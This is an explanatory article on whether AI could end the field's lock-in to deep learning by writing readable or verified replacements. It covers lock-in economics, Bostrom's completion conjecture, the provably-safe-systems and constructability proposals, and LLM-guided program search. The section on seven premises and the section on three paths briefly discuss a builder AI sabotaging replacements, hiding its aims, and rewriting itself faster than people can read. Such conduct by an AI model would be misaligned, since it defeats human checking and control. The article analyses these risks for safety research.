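# Whether advanced AI could undo the lock-in to deep learning by building its own replacements

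## Paradigms, lock-in and the claim that technology is eventually completed

Deep learning is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Engineers set up a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, feed it examples, and run an automatic procedure that changes the numbers until the outputs fit. Nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems of 2026 are built this way, including the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Engineers can inspect every number inside such a system and still be unable to explain why it gave one answer rather than another, or to predict what it will do in an untested situation.

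A paradigm is a shared way of building a technology, including its methods, tools, skills and measures of success. Paradigm lock-in occurs when a field stays with one paradigm because switching has become difficult or expensive, whether or not an alternative would be better. Some researchers worry that the field of AI is becoming locked into deep learning. Others think any such lock-in would be temporary, because capable neural networks could later write readable programs, proofs and verified code that do the networks' jobs instead. Critics reply that competition, cost and dependence would keep the networks in place, or that the networks would become dangerous before they could be replaced. The dispute involves both engineering and older ideas from economics and philosophy about how one technology replaces another.

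### What a trained network is

A neural network consists of many small units. Each unit receives some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple curve:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. The units sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The weights hold what the network has learned, and a large language model can have hundreds of billions of them.

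Training starts from random weights. The engineers define a loss L, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. For a language model the loss is high when the model gave little probability to the word that really came next in a text. Calculus supplies the slope of the loss for every weight, that is, how much L would change if that weight moved slightly. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step downhill,

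w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step, and repeats this on fresh examples a great many times. Nothing in the procedure favours weights that a person could understand.

Most current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through dozens of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention computes how relevant every earlier token is to the current one and mixes in information from each in proportion. Ordinary units of the kind described above then process each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

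A very small network shows why weights can't be read as instructions. Suppose three ReLU units compute ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b) and ReLU(−b). Adding the first two outputs and subtracting the third gives the larger of a and b. This is easy to follow because a person chose the weights. But doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weight out of it doesn't change the network's output, so infinitely many sets of weights compute the same thing, and gradient descent may find any of them. It may also find a set that spreads the comparison over forty units, none of which does it alone, and that gives the right answer only for numbers of the size that appeared in training. In a large model, one weight takes part in calculations about grammar, chemistry and much else, and its value means nothing apart from the values of the others. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work backwards from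 the weights to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations.

### A program, a specification and a proof

By contrast, a program for sorting a list of numbers can be described completely in words. It starts with an empty output list, takes the input numbers one at a time, and puts each into the output just before the first larger number, or at the end if there is none. A competent person can follow every step and work out what the program will do to any list.

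A specification is a precise statement of what a program must and must not do. A specification for sorting requires that no number in the output is larger than the one after it, and that the output contains exactly the numbers of the input, each the same number of times. Without the second requirement, a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the specification.

The proof that the program meets the specification is by induction. The empty output list is in order. If the output is in order so far, then inserting the next number just before the first larger one keeps it in order and adds exactly that number. So after the program inserts the last number, the output is in order and complete, whatever the input was. Formal verification means writing such a proof in a language that a computer can check line by line. The proof covers every possible list, including all those that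 a million successful tests would leave untested.

In practice, a network trained on examples of sorted lists can only be checked by testing. Researchers can prove some narrow facts about small networks, but a large network has no equivalent of the "so far" statement that the argument above relies on. Sorting is also unusually easy to specify, because two clauses fully describe the desired result. Nobody has written a specification that captures what makes a good translation of a poem.

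### How lock-in arises

Economists developed the theory of lock-in using the history of the typewriter. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) defines a process as path-dependent if remote events, including accidents, can have an important influence on where it ends up, and traces why keyboards begin with those six letters. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his machine by trial and error because neighbouring typebars jammed when struck in quick succession. The gunmaker Remington took over the manufacturing in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 of these machines, and rivals were already selling designs with no typebars to jam. Then touch typing appeared, and its teachers taught it on Remington's layout. Typists learned the layout that most machines had, which gave offices a reason to keep buying machines with that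 layout.

David names three causes of lock-in. The parts of the system have to fit each other, as the arrangement of the keys has to match what the typist has memorized. The system gets cheaper for each user as more people use it. And some investments are nearly irreversible. Retraining a typist cost more than changing a machine's keys, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

The economist Brian Arthur turned the second ingredient into mathematics, first in a working paper and then in the article that made the idea famous. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines two technologies, A and B, and a line of adopters who arrive one by one in random order. Half of them, the R-types, naturally prefer A, and the S-types prefer B. Each technology pays more the more people have already chosen it:

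| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S-type | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters of A and B, and r and s set how strongly popularity raises the payoff. An S-type chooses A despite preferring B once a_S + s·n_A exceeds b_S + s·n_B. This happens when A's lead, n_A − n_B, passes (b_S − a_S)/s, and from then on everyone chooses A.

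In an example from Puffert's encyclopedia survey *Path Dependence*, an adopter's preferred technology starts with a payoff of 10 and the other with 8, and every ten adopters add 1 to a technology's payoff. The critical lead is then 2/0.1 = 20. Until one technology reaches it, the lead rises and falls like a running tally of coin tosses. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats this as a random walk between two absorbing barriers and shows that one technology is certain to win eventually. With Puffert's numbers, that takes a little over 400 arrivals on average, and a lead of ten gives the leading technology roughly a three-in-four chance of winning.

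The same numbers show why small incentives fail after lock-in. Suppose A is 100 adopters ahead. An S-type newcomer now gets 8 more from A than from B, and an R-type gets 12 more. A large enough subsidy for B would still work, but one below 8 changes nobody's choice, and the amount needed rises with every further adopter of A. This is the sense in which Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, calls the outcome hard to change by standard taxes or subsidies.

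In the model so far, neither technology is better than the other. In a variant, the first adopter of A gets a payoff of 10 and someone who adopts it after ninety others gets 19, while the corresponding payoffs for B are 4 and 31. Every newcomer who considers only the current payoff picks A, so nobody adopts B, although a hundred adopters of B would have received 1,750 in total, against 1,450 for A.

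### Is lasting inferior lock-in rare?

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of this literature, think that real markets seldom behave like the variant. If B would eventually pay so much more, somebody could profit by owning B, selling it below cost to the first users and raising the price later. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they point out that an inferior technology can still win only if some people know that B is better and yet pass up the profit, while the adopters know nothing beyond their own immediate payoff. They call these conditions very restrictive. They also separate cases that other writers confuse. Sometimes history fixes one of several equally good options, which does no harm. Sometimes people make a choice that later turns out badly but was sensible given what they knew. The market has failed only if people knew of a better, feasible option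 and did not take it, and Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that anyone has documented such a case.

Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger argument about keyboards. David relied on wartime US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis found those experiments dubious and cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent. Puffert reports a higher estimate of about 10 per cent, from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman, but accepts that retraining would cost more than it gained. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further, describing QWERTY and its foreign variants as highly efficient adaptations to their own settings.

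The case of British coal wagons is harder to dismiss. British railways hauled coal in tiny wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert recounts an estimate by the historian Peter Scott that larger wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 per cent and returned about 24 per cent a year to society. No railway could collect that return, because the collieries owned many of the wagons, regulation protected their rights, and the savings would not arrive until most of the old wagons were gone. The small wagons disappeared after the government nationalised the railways and the coal industry. The size of the loss is open to dispute, since Van Vleck had defended the small wagons as a cheap delivery system, though Scott's evidence is that few coal users benefited from small deliveries.

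The wagons are relevant to AI because of who would have gained from a switch. Liebowitz and Margolis's remedy relies on profit, so it should work if customers prefer a readable AI system. It works much less well if a large part of the benefit is safety for the public, because the firm paying for the switch cannot charge for that.

### Light-water reactors

Deep learning improves with each round of investment, whereas a keyboard layout does not improve as more people type on it. The closest precedent for this is nuclear power. Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary water as coolant, a design that engineers adapted from submarines. Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* attributes the design's dominance largely to early adoption and heavy development, and reports that experts consider it inferior to other designs. In Puffert's summary, the Cold War made it politically valuable to show off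 peaceful nuclear power quickly, and that mattered more than finding the best reactor. Each plant then taught engineers more about the design, which made it the rational choice for the next plant too.

The weak point is the claim that the dominant reactor design is "inferior". Nobody has developed the alternatives to the same extent, so the claim rests on engineering judgement about reactors that might have existed. Any claim that readable AI would have matched deep learning with the same funding has the same weakness. Comparing performance today cannot settle either question, because the incumbent's lead is partly due to the money spent on it.

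### Slow, costly and impossible to leave

"Lock-in" covers situations of very different strength, and much of the disagreement about AI comes from sliding between them.

An incumbent technology is *slow to leave* when it will eventually be replaced without any special effort. For example, a factory keeps its old machines while their running costs are below the full cost of new ones, and replaces them when they wear out, so the lock-in lasts as long as the equipment does.

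An incumbent technology is *costly to leave* when waiting does not make switching easier. Railway track and wheels wear out at different times, and each replacement has to fit the parts still in use, so the old gauge persists. To change it, someone has to pay for a conversion or get many people to switch at once. The statistician Cosma Shalizi writes in his notebook page *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* that unless the present value of the gain exceeds the switching cost, C, staying put is an equilibrium, even though everyone might be better off elsewhere. If a switch saves G every year for good and the discount rate is ρ, it pays when G/ρ > C. Converting Spain's railways to the standard gauge would cost an estimated $5 billion, so at a 5 per cent discount rate it would have to save more than $250 million a year. Chips, software tools and trained engineers all add to C for deep learning.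 The proposal that AI should build its own replacement relies on C falling steeply once machines do most of the rewriting.

An incumbent is *impossible to leave* when no gain, however large, would lead to a switch, because nobody remains who could make it. None of the economic examples meets this definition. Arthur's model has a point of no return, but only because it leaves out prices, strategy and newly invented rivals. He illustrates it with an island where drivers settle by chance on one side of the road. Sweden was in that position, and it switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in a single day in 1967. For AI, the events that could make an incumbent impossible to leave are human extinction and a permanent loss of control to AI systems.

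### The technological completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most general reason to expect lock-in to end. Under his technological completion conjecture, published in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), humanity will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology", provided that scientific and technological development does not effectively cease. If this is right, the short-term path of research affects only when a capability arrives. A neglected line of work would eventually succeed, either because an indirect route opens or because general progress makes the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

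Bostrom names two ways in which the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort achieves it, or a technology might be within reach but never developed, even though research continues elsewhere. Lock-in could make the conjecture false in the second way, if deep learning absorbed money and talent for so long that nobody ever built the alternative. This seems unlikely if the lock-in is merely slow or expensive to leave. Arthur's mechanism widens the gap between incumbent and rival, but it does not make the rival harder to build, and if the rival takes little effort, a few persistent people could build it. The conjecture sets no date, so a long delay would not refute it, but it is also a weak guide to what will happen in any particular century.

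Even if the conjecture is true, it does not imply that deep learning will be replaced. It concerns capabilities, and neural networks already supply many of the ones people care about. It implies that a readable program will be developed to do the same job only if doing the job in a way people can check counts as an important capability, and only if such a program is possible. Bostrom also says explicitly that obtaining a capability does not mean anyone will use it. Lock-in can hold back adoption indefinitely without preventing invention. Canada built heavy-water reactors and Britain built gas-cooled ones, but light-water reactors still dominate.

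The conjecture applies only if effort continues, so it allows for lock-in that is impossible to leave. If a catastrophe ended research, the readable systems would never arrive, but the conjecture would still be true because its condition would not have been met.

Bostrom had already drawn a practical conclusion in 2002. Since the order of inventions can matter even if the final list does not, he argued, societies should try to slow harmful technologies and speed up protective ones. He calls this differential technological development, and the philosopher Toby Ord endorsed it in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that growth must level off at physical limits, so the general speed of progress matters less over the very long run than the order. The order matters more when lock-in is stronger. If an incumbent technology is easy to leave, bringing verified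 software forward by ten years gains ten years of its benefits and prevents any irreversible harm that would have happened in that time. If leaving is hard, those ten years could also decide which technology people build on and stay with.

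## The proposal to use neural networks to replace neural networks

Two works set out in detail how AI could build replacements for neural networks. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose using AI to turn what neural networks have learned into ordinary software with a mathematical proof of its safety. In *Constructability*, an April 2024 online post from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, Segerie and Gédéon propose using language models to write AI systems in plain code, one reviewed change at a time.

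### Why networks win, and at what

Tegmark and Omohundro attribute the success of neural networks to how they learn. One backward pass through a network gives the slope of the error for every weight, and takes a few times as much computation as running the network once. A program has no such slopes. Changing "larger" to "smaller" in a sorting program reverses the order of the list, and deleting the word may stop the program from running. Neither result shows how to improve the program. A computer searching for a program therefore has to try candidates, and even a language with fifty symbols allows about 10³⁴ programs of twenty symbols.

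The slopes no longer matter once training is over. A trained network is one way of organising a large amount of parallel arithmetic, and ordinary software can organise it just as well. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that opacity helps with learning but not with execution, so engineers could use a network to find a good method and then run it without the network. They expect the result to be at least as fast, and possibly faster, because networks do worse than older methods at some basic tasks, such as estimating values between known data points.

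The argument is partly sound. Any trained network can immediately become ordinary code, since a programmer can write out its multiplications, but that code gives the same answers at about the same speed and is as opaque as the weights. The proposal also needs the network to have found a method that people can state without listing the weights. This is plausible for sorting a list or steering a rocket, but much less so for recognising a face, where the method may consist of a huge number of small facts about noses and lighting. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, includes rewriting learned algorithms as verified code among its priorities, but only for subsets of what a model knows. Its example is a physicist who could program a rocket-steering algorithm but not the image processing she uses to recognise her mother.

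Some evidence on speed comes from small problems. In *Code to Control* (2026), a language model wrote controllers for Atari video games. The controller chose its next action faster than a network trained on the games by PPO, a standard trial-and-error method. But the comparison covers only games for which a language model can write a good controller, and the doubt is about tasks for which it can't.

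### Verified code in three steps

The programme has three steps:

1. Use AI to discover algorithms and knowledge.
2. Use AI to rewrite them as proof-carrying code, meaning software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification.
3. Create a worldwide standard for chips and operating systems that run only code with such a proof, with stricter specifications where the risk is greater.

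For the rewriting, people decide on the specification, and AI helps them notice what they have left out. AI then writes the code and a proof that it meets the specification. People write the program that checks the proof, which AI is not allowed to change. This works because a proof can be very hard to find and still easy to check. For example, a checker for Metamath, a database of formal mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python. Nobody would need to understand the code or the proof, or to trust the AI that produced them.

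Tegmark and Omohundro propose that the powerful systems at the end of this process would generally not be neural networks, an idea they call "controversial." Their reason is that the insides of a language model look far too messy for anyone to prove much about them.

Tegmark and Omohundro describe two routes from a network's knowledge to code. In one, the model writes the program itself, much as a physicist who can guess where a ball will land can also write down the law of gravity. Humans are the only species that does this well, so a model might need roughly human-level general ability first, which Tegmark and Omohundro fear may be too late. In the other, which they call artificial neuroscience, a separate AI examines the network's weights and works out what the network is computing. The researcher has an advantage over someone studying a brain, because every weight and every unit's activity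 can be inspected. This route doesn't require a model that can explain itself, but it does require a computation that can be broken into pieces somebody could write down.

The subtitle of their paper describes provable safety as the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states. So if no proof exists that it will never do some forbidden thing, some sequence of events must lead it to do that thing, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find that sequence.

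The theorem is weaker than the subtitle suggests. It guarantees that a safe machine has a proof of safety, but the proof could be too long for anyone to write down. It also applies to neural networks, since they are finite too, so it gives no reason to prefer ordinary code. That preference rests entirely on the practical point about messiness. The proof also covers only a mathematical description of the machine, which may not fit the real one.

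### Building AI by pull request

Segerie and Gédéon want to develop AI the way programmers usually develop shared software, instead of by gradient descent. A programmer proposes a change, called a pull request, which shows the lines to add and remove, and others inspect it before it goes in. Segerie and Gédéon start from a plainly coded system, which a language model may have written. When the system fails at something, a language model proposes a correction. Other models review it, automatic tests check each part, the system runs in a simulation, and people audit the result before anyone deploys it.

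Suppose a program for ranking job applicants has started to mark down résumés that contain feminine words. If the program is a neural network, the fault is spread over many weights, and removing it usually means more training, which may not work. If the program is plainly coded, the fault is a rule that an engineer can find, trace to the change that introduced it, and delete. Segerie and Gédéon accept that early versions would be hybrids, with small networks doing narrow tasks such as recognising a petal. Their own prototype, a flower recogniser, is a hybrid of this kind.

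They ask for less than Tegmark and Omohundro do. They think readable code should be "orders of magnitude" easier to produce than proofs, and they distrust proofs about the physical world because those depend on a very detailed and accurate model of it. So "replacement" in this debate can mean either a verified program, which may be too long and strange for a person to read, or a readable program, which may have no proof.

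Their best historical example is Stockfish, a chess engine that played far better than any human without using deep learning. Between versions 1 and 10 its rating rose from 2748 to 3528 while its code stayed at around 14,000 lines, so it improved without becoming too large to follow. Its later history weakens the example. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network for judging positions because it made the engine stronger, even though chess has simple rules and plain code already played it at a superhuman level.

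Segerie and Gédéon identify the central uncertainty as how far a system must be one densely connected whole, like a transformer, for its abilities to be general. They call this question "non-connectionism scalability" and leave it open. They argue that the history of AI doesn't count against their proposal. The computer scientist Rich Sutton concluded in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" that methods that exploit more computing power beat methods built on human insight. Segerie and Gédéon reply that having language models write and test enormous amounts of code also exploits computing power.

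Manifund's *Investigating constructability as a safer approach to machine-learning* sought funds for one or two months of experiments, but is listed as having raised nothing. A commenter who offered to contribute nevertheless thought that fully plain-coded versions of the AI systems people worry about most were very likely a dead end, and that splitting one large model into several smaller ones would be more useful. Gédéon replied that she expected those first splits to lose the most performance, with the later steps into plain code losing less. She also reported a problem from the prototype: a later part can adapt to an earlier part that has learned the wrong task, so good overall accuracy does not show that each part performs its labelled task.

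### Three paths and a "liberation speed"

In a comment below the post, Segerie and Gédéon list what a strong language model might build, from a transparent program for filtering résumés up to a readable version of its own successor. They sort these into three paths and roughly rate each.

| Path | What models build | Feasibility, in their judgement | Safety, in their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
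| Comprehensive AI services | Many narrow readable systems that work together, such as a household robot that cannot learn | Very feasible | Very safe, but unstable in the very long run |
| Liberation | A readable system more capable than the network that wrote it | Feasible | Unsafe, but could allow an action that makes the world stable |
| Guided meditation | Readable versions of older models, then gradually of newer ones, with much human help | Very hard | Fairly safe, and could lead to a safer technology than deep learning |

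The researcher Eric Drexler uses "comprehensive AI services" to mean a world of many specialised systems with no single general agent. The proposal's preferred goal is the household robot. Its proponents write that a jailbreak might turn a neural robot against its owner, while their robot would lack the code for anything except its chores.

Liberation depends on a "liberation speed", the generation n at which a model GPT-n could directly code GPT-p, with p greater than n. (The French term for escape velocity is *vitesse de libération*.) The numbers stand for successive generations of language model, as imagined in 2024. Let r(n) be the most advanced generation whose abilities generation n can reproduce in readable code. The proposal's examples include GPT-6 writing a readable GPT-4, which would mean r(6) = 4, as well as a readable GPT-6 and GPT-7. Liberation speed is the smallest n for which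 r(n) > n.

Below that speed, readable systems trail the networks that write them. If r(n) is always n − 2, a developer who insists on readable code is always two generations behind one who doesn't. That lag might be acceptable for filtering résumés but hopeless in a race to build the strongest system. Above that speed, developers can make progress without training another network, because the readable system can write the next one. This ability also makes the path dangerous, since readable code doesn't help much if the system rewrites itself faster than people can read. Segerie and Gédéon put "foom?", slang for runaway self-improvement, beside the most ambitious version of this path.

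The post rates liberation as easier than guided meditation, even though liberation needs a model that can outdo itself. Presumably this is because liberation relies on a very capable future model, whereas guided meditation would start with weaker ones and a lot of human work. None of the ratings is based on an experiment, and the post describes itself as armchair reasoning.

### What would count as dissolving the lock-in

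The paths lead to different outcomes, so the claim that AI will end the lock-in needs a definition. We can reasonably say the lock-in has ended for a particular job when two conditions hold. People actually use a system for that job that they can read, or prove the relevant properties of, and they can run, repair and improve it without the kind of network it replaced. Deep learning as a whole is no longer locked in when this is true of most of the jobs that matter. We can apply this definition by imagining that every opaque network is switched off and considering what would stop working, immediately and a few years later.

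A company uses a neural network to find order numbers in emails. A language model finds that order numbers always consist of two capital letters, a hyphen and six digits, and writes a one-line rule to match them. The company then deletes the network. This meets the definition because a programmer can read the rule and change it when the company adds a digit, and the language model that wrote it is no longer needed. A commenter on *Constructability* pointed out that people who replace classifiers this way are already carrying out the proposal.

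In a larger example, *AutoHarness* (2026) used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to write complete strategies for sixteen one-player text games as Python programs, improving each over an average of about 89 rounds. The finished programs play without any language model and cost almost nothing to run, while testing GPT-5.2 on the same games cost about $640. The experiment excluded two-player games, which often require a program to search through an opponent's possible replies during play. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026), coding agents similarly write the strategy, after reading the environment's source code. Access to that code makes the task much easier, but most real-world environments have no source code to read.

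A neural network can be placed behind a verified safety check. For a power grid, the network suggests settings, and a verified program accepts only those that come with a proof that no line will overload. Tegmark and Omohundro also endorse this arrangement, since even an inscrutable AI can be required to supply safety proofs for the actions it recommends. It may deliver a large share of the safety benefit, but it does not end the lock-in, because the grid still needs the network to suggest settings. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about agents whose software checks a model's proposals, which still include neural inference as a component. Its formal framework also shows that if the acceptance rule stays fixed, changing the network can alter how often the system finds an acceptable answer but not which tasks it can be credited with solving. The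 check therefore makes it easier to replace the network with another, or eventually with a readable program, because the standard a replacement must meet already exists.

**AI designs a new architecture that is equally opaque.** AI researchers' own models might invent something that isn't a transformer, or even a neural network, and that beats everything else within a year. Under the definition above, the lock-in would remain, because people could neither read the new design nor prove much about it. An economist could still fairly say that the lock-in had ended, since the field would have left the incumbent. Safety could even get worse if interpretability tools built for transformers stopped working. Transformers displaced recurrent networks for language within a few years, so the field already moves quickly from one opaque design to another when the new one performs better, and the difficult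 change is to a readable design.

**A readable system may still need a neural network to maintain it.** A tax program in plain code could decide every case without a network, yet still depend on one if the law changed each year and only a language model could revise the program's four million lines in time. If every network stopped today, the program would work tomorrow but be wrong once the tax law changed. The lock-in to deep learning would therefore remain only for maintenance. It would end completely if people could take over that work at a price they were willing to pay, or if a readable system could do it.

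The last case is the most important because both proposals lead to it by default. Segerie and Gédéon's household robot can't learn, so every improvement has to come from the network that writes its code, which stays confined in a laboratory. Tegmark and Omohundro use networks for discovery because learning is what networks do best. If they are right about that, the field will keep needing networks to learn anything new, and their programme moves deep learning from deployed products to the development process. That would still be a big improvement in safety, since the public would no longer rely directly on systems that nobody understands. Only guided meditation and liberation aim to remove networks from development as well.

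### Seven premises

For advanced AI to undo the lock-in by building replacements, all of the following have to be true.

1. AI can generate candidate replacements for the networks in use.
2. People, or simple programs that people trust, can check that a replacement does what it should.
3. A replacement can hold enough of the network's competence to do the job.
4. The builder can be relied on, so that it neither sabotages the replacement nor quietly cuts corners.
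5. The switch is affordable.
6. Someone with the power to switch wants to.
7. All of this happens before irreversible harm occurs.

Both proposals rely mostly on trends to defend the claim about generating replacements, and those trends have since moved in their favour. The clearest sign comes from Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that uses AI to produce formally verified systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that the agency cancelled a plan to fund specialised AI for the work because he now expected general models to gain many of the necessary abilities by default. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), which restates the programme's thesis, cites a model that rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job estimated to take human engineers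 between 2 and 17 weeks. Rebuilding a program is easier than replacing a network, though, because the original program already shows that code can do the job.

Tegmark and Omohundro's argument about checking is strong except on the specification. Their suggested early targets are mostly easy to specify, such as the rule that nobody gains access to a computer without valid credentials, and they postpone "don't drive humanity extinct". Segerie and Gédéon rely on reviews and heavy testing, citing the database program SQLite, which has 590 lines of tests for every line of code. A commenter replied by pointing to the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and concluded that catching all sabotage would require catching all bugs.

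Neither proposal shows that the replacements can be competent enough. Tegmark and Omohundro largely assume they can, because their claim that performance won't suffer applies only once a good algorithm exists. Segerie and Gédéon treat this as an open question.

The proposals differ sharply over how much to rely on the honesty of the AI that builds the replacement. Tegmark and Omohundro try to make its honesty irrelevant by requiring proofs, whose correctness doesn't depend on who wrote them. Their approach still relies somewhat on honesty when AI helps people write the specification, because a dishonest assistant could leave something out. Without proofs, Segerie and Gédéon confine the builder to a laboratory and adopt the "working hypothesis" that they can neglect deep deception, in which a model hides its aims from those who test it.

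Neither work estimates the cost of the switch. Tegmark and Omohundro ask how much of a $105 trillion world economy human survival is worth, but that only helps determine how much people should be willing to pay. Segerie and Gédéon hope that plain code will run faster and learn from less data, and those savings might cover the cost of the switch.

The premise that someone powerful wants to switch has the least support. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine governments requiring proofs from AI developers as they now require clinical trials from drug companies, with chips that enforce the rule automatically, but they see little sign that regulation will withstand competitive pressure. Segerie and Gédéon's plan needs a multinational agreement to keep powerful AI inside laboratories, which they concede the world does not seem to be moving towards. ARIA had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should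 operate only behind verified "gatekeepers", but Ammann reports that timely international consensus on this has become less likely.

Tegmark and Omohundro raise the problem of timing and suggest extraction from the weights as a possible way around it. Segerie and Gédéon give no schedule.

If each of the seven conditions had a 90 per cent chance of being met and they were independent, the chance of meeting all seven would be about 48 per cent. They aren't independent, because a much better coding model would make replacements easier to generate, check and afford. But that model would also be harder to match in readable code and more tempting to keep.

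The narrower goal of locking down nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, which Tegmark and Omohundro put first, requires neither a readable chatbot nor the consent of every AI company. ARIA has moved in this direction. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. Such a firewall would hinder a dangerous AI, but it would replace ordinary unverified code, so building it would not weaken deep learning's position.

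## Program search guided by language models

Of the seven premises, the claim that AI can generate candidate replacements has the most experimental evidence, most of it from one method. A language model proposes programs, ordinary software runs and scores them, and the best ones go back into the model's input for the next round. Researchers have used this method to find mathematical objects, schedule jobs in data centres and play video games. In several of the best-known cases, the new code replaced older conventional code, and only some cases used a program in place of a neural network.

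### The loop

Program synthesis means constructing a program automatically from examples, tests or a specification. The main obstacle is that the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. *Synthesizing Loop-Free Programs with Rust and Z3* (Fitzgerald, 2020) explains that trying every program of one length before moving on to the next doesn't scale. To get around this, older tools ruled out large groups of programs at once or handled only easier cases, such as short programs without loops.

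The newer method replaces the exhaustive list with a language model's guesses:

```
pool = [starting program]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent, others = choose good but varied programs from pool
    change = language_model(task, parent, others, their scores)
    child  = parent with the change applied
    score  = evaluate(child)
    if child runs and gives valid output:
        add child and its score to pool
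return the best program in pool
```

People usually write `evaluate`, and in the simplest cases it involves no AI. For a sorting program, it could run the program on a thousand lists and count how many the program sorts correctly.

The pool has to stay varied because a search that keeps only its best program gets stuck once no small change improves that program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two common remedies. One keeps separate pools, called islands, so that a strong program in one doesn't crowd out a promising but weak idea in another. The other, called MAP-Elites, sorts programs by features such as length or complexity and keeps the best of each kind, so a short program competes only with other short ones.

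The language model makes the search feasible because its guesses are far better than random. If a model gives each correct next symbol a probability of one half, it will write a particular twenty-symbol program about once in a million (2²⁰) attempts. Random guessing in the fifty-symbol language described earlier would need about 10³⁴. Keeping partial successes helps just as much. Suppose a good program is fifteen changes away from the starting one and the model finds each right change once in a hundred tries. Making all fifteen at once would take about 10³⁰ tries, but making them one at a time and keeping each success takes about 1,500. This works only if the score goes up after each change, so it fails with a test that gives no credit until the program is perfect.

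Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) tested these ideas by removing parts of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system. The results were significantly worse when the model always started from the same initial program instead of building on earlier successes, and when they used only a small model.

*Code to Control*, the work on Atari controllers, shows why the search needs a scorer as well as a model. Over 360 episodes, every program the model wrote was valid Python and none crashed. But 72 per cent of the episodes scored below the best earlier episode in the same run, and 28 per cent scored more than a quarter lower than the episode just before. The model reliably wrote working code but did not reliably improve it, so the scorer had to select the better programs.

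### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in 2023, tested whether a language model could help discover something new, using the cap set problem. The problem is set in a grid with n dimensions and three positions, 0, 1 and 2, along each one. The goal is to find the largest cap set, meaning the largest set of points with no three on a line. Three points lie on a line if their coordinates add up to a multiple of three in every dimension. In two dimensions the largest cap set has four points, such as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and *X-evolve* (2025) calculates that an exhaustive search for a cap set of 512 points would mean checking about 10⁷⁷⁹ sets.

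*Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) describes how the search for large cap sets divides into three functions. `priority` gives every point a number. `solve` goes through the points in order of that number and adds each one unless it would complete a line. `evaluate` returns the size of the result. The language model writes only `priority`, so every candidate produces a genuine cap set and the score is exact. If `solve` took the points in dictionary order, it would end up with all the points that contain no 2, which in eight dimensions is 2⁸ = 256 points. FunSearch found a priority function that produces a cap set of 512 points, the largest known in that dimension.

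The winning programs were short, since FunSearch evolved at most 10 to 20 lines of Python, and people learned from reading them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how the programs revealed symmetries in the solutions. A list of 512 points, or a network that produced them, would have been much less useful for finding these symmetries. The researchers then restricted the search to solutions with those symmetries, and soon achieved the largest improvement in 20 years to the lower bound on how fast cap sets grow. X-evolve later used a symmetry that came from FunSearch to raise the bound slightly again.

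It is less clear how much the model understood. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) classifies FunSearch as a form of enumerative search, because it generated candidates and tested them until one beat the record, and the model's training data apparently contained nothing specific to the problem. But the FunSearch team could not get the same results for a related construction with a logic solver or random mutations, so the model's tendency to write sensible-looking code did make a difference. Repeating the experiment now wouldn't settle the question, because newer models may have been trained on the record-breaking program.

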